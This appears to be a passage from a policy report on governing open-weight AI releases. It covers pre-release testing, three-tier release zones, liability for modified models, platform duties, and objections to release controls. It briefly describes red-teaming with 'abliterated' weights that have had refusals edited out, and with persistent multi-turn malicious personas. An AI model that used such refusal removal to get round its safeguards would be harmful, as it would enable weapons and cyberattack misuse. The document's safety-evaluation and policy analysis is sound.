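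A more recent release shows what a smaller developer can do. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Swiss team behind the model tests every release candidate by hand. For weapons, dual-use skills, disinformation and child sexual abuse material, the team also tests "abliterated" versions, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. With the unedited versions, testers play a malicious user who claims harmless reasons and keeps trying over several conversations. Three outside organisations get early access: a security company to test hacking skills, the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus to assess overall risk, and the government's Spiez Laboratory to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. The head of safety and security then makes a recommendation that informs the release decision.

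Removing refusals is a weaker test than OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss, but it costs very little.

The difference in cost also matters legally. In European Union law, proportionality means roughly that a requirement must suit its purpose and be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies this principle to the model evaluations that the EU requires and calls for researchers to document how effective and how burdensome their tests are. Paskov and colleagues want evaluations to reflect the extra risks of open weights, which will often mean more testing, while proportionality favors a cheaper test if it works as well. These aims can be reconciled if someone runs both the cheap and the expensive tests on the same models. If removing refusals reveals nearly everything that a multimillion-dollar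 training run does, a regulator can require the cheap test alone. Otherwise, the regulator has a reason to demand more from developers of the strongest models.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues turn the results of such tests into a release decision by sorting models into three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have stripped of refusals or trained for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, then watches for reports of their effects |
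| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms | Releases in stages, gives access to vetted researchers or approved users, or offers the model through its own interface while it evaluates a release of the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

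Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose filters and account checks remove some of the risk. They also want risk estimates for open-weight models to state that they are more uncertain.

Yellow is the most useful zone because it turns a yes-or-no decision into a choice among several kinds of access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes release tiers based on demonstrated safety and the context of use. But for open weights, yellow can only be a stage before the final decision. Once the developer publishes the weights, its staged access and user checks no longer limit anyone. If the developer later decides the model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on others to respond.

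Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened its interface to customers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Epoch AI's later work on Firefox confirmed that the model's hacking skills justified caution.

The staged release probably helped defenders less than the description suggests. Z.ai held back the weights for only about two weeks, while a typical fix takes 43 days, so most flaws that a partner found on the first day would still have been unpatched when attackers got the model. Two weeks is enough time to test a model and warn a few software makers, but not for most organisations to install the updates. Z.ai also helped write the framework, so the use of this release as an example isn't an independent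 judgement that it went well.

The framework also has a moving baseline, because it matches the amount of testing to a model's position relative to the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier get the most testing, those level with it get standard protocols, and those well below it get lighter measures. An unchanged open-weight model would therefore need less testing as closed companies advanced, even though it could do just as much harm. The red lines should catch the worst cases, because they don't depend on what other models can do. A developer would do well to apply them before considering the closed frontier.

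### Who answers for a modified model?

If a developer releases a model in the green zone and someone else trains it to write malware, courts or lawmakers have to decide which of them is responsible. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there were no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user of an open-weight model. They asked developers to state which precautions they take themselves and which they leave to others. Two years later, Tse and colleagues wrote that it was still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

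The EU has gone furthest towards an answer. Its AI Act partly exempts open models, but according to Tse and colleagues, providers of openly licensed models that pose a "systemic risk" must still evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

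Under that test, a company that only compresses a model to run on cheaper machines would normally not become a provider. Someone who removes the refusals from a very capable model might, since this changes the risk a lot even though it hardly changes the capabilities. But an anonymous uploader is unlikely to run safety evaluations or report incidents, so the rule works best for companies that regulators can find.

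It may also miss gradual changes. Suppose five people fine-tune a model in turn, and each makes a change too small to count as significant. The last version could differ greatly from the original, even though none of the five became its provider. A regulator could catch this by comparing each version with the base model instead of its immediate parent, which would require the ancestry records described earlier.

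China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, emphasises shared duties. According to Tse and colleagues, its AI Safety Governance Framework calls on model providers and open-source communities to develop common rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These prohibitions help only if they reach the people who run the model. Derivatives on Hugging Face often drop such terms, so TC260's approach depends on platforms to pass them on.

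### Duties for platforms and clouds

The developer of an open-weight model can't watch its users, but Kapoor and colleagues suggest that it could monitor or block misuse by working with the companies that host the model.

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require developers, companies that host and run models, companies that offer AI applications, and users to secure the systems they control. This fits an ecosystem with many operators better than a law aimed only at developers. It would still not stop someone who deliberately runs a stolen or altered model at home, because that person has no interest in complying.

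Hosts can make misuse harder only if enough of them act against it. A customer needs time and perhaps money to find a host that doesn't, which may stop a hobbyist but not a professional group. Requiring hosts to act makes the most sense for large models, because few people can run them without a host or a cloud provider.

Platforms that distribute weights could also check who downloads the riskiest models. Tse and colleagues see them as the natural place for such checks once the developer no longer controls access. However, Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to identify and remove models that violate even their current content policies, and testing thousands of uploads for hidden abilities would be much harder.

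The United States has also begun to regulate remote access to computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Previously, these companies could use chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import.

The rule may slow the training of future open-weight models, since many of the best come from China, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. Whether it applies also depends on who the customer is, not on what the model can do. A Chinese company faces the same restriction whether or not it publishes its weights, and the rule doesn't restrict an American company that publishes a dangerous model. It could also encourage open release, because a tighter supply of processors would give companies like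 Moonshot more reason to let foreign clouds serve their models.

### Objections to controlling releases

Advocates of openness object that these rules count the harm from releasing a model more carefully than the harm from withholding it. Kapoor and colleagues say open weights benefit the public by letting more people decide how a model should behave, adapt it to neglected languages, examine it for flaws and compete with the companies that made it. Scientists can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. If many businesses rely on one closed model, they may all fail together.

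The same researchers warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because people can get around its safeguards too. A fair comparison is between an open release and a closed one with realistic, imperfect filters.

Staged or restricted access can preserve some of these benefits. Vetted researchers can study the weights, and selected defenders can use the model early. But the company can withdraw that access. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines, or a security team that can't risk losing its tools during an attack, needs weights it can keep. That is a strong reason to publish weights without further conditions when a model is well below any dangerous threshold. Tse and colleagues accept this point and limit their framework to models near the frontier in risky fields.

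Other sceptics doubt that restrictions can work at all. Governments have acknowledged that restricting the release of frontier weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds no clear mechanism for doing it. A company that holds back alone loses customers to its rivals, and a country that does so may fear falling behind. Restricting a release also requires more confidence in the evidence than current tests provide. The paper quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

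*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and urges societies to prepare for it. It also calls managing their risks an area of mutual interest between countries, because the weights cross borders. An agreement on when to delay a release would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting alone. Such an agreement would still need a common test and some way to detect cheating.

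The sceptics' argument is weaker for models that nobody has published yet than for those people have already downloaded. Holding back a new model for three months gives defenders three more months to prepare, if no equivalent appears in the meantime. Controls on modified versions can also help after the base model has spread. Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a phone, but they thought platforms could crack down on versions tailored to make fake sexual images, and on the images themselves. This works because many of the people who misuse these models rely on public sites to find them. A professional hacking group that makes its own modifications doesn't need those sites, so the decision to publish the base model matters much more in that case.
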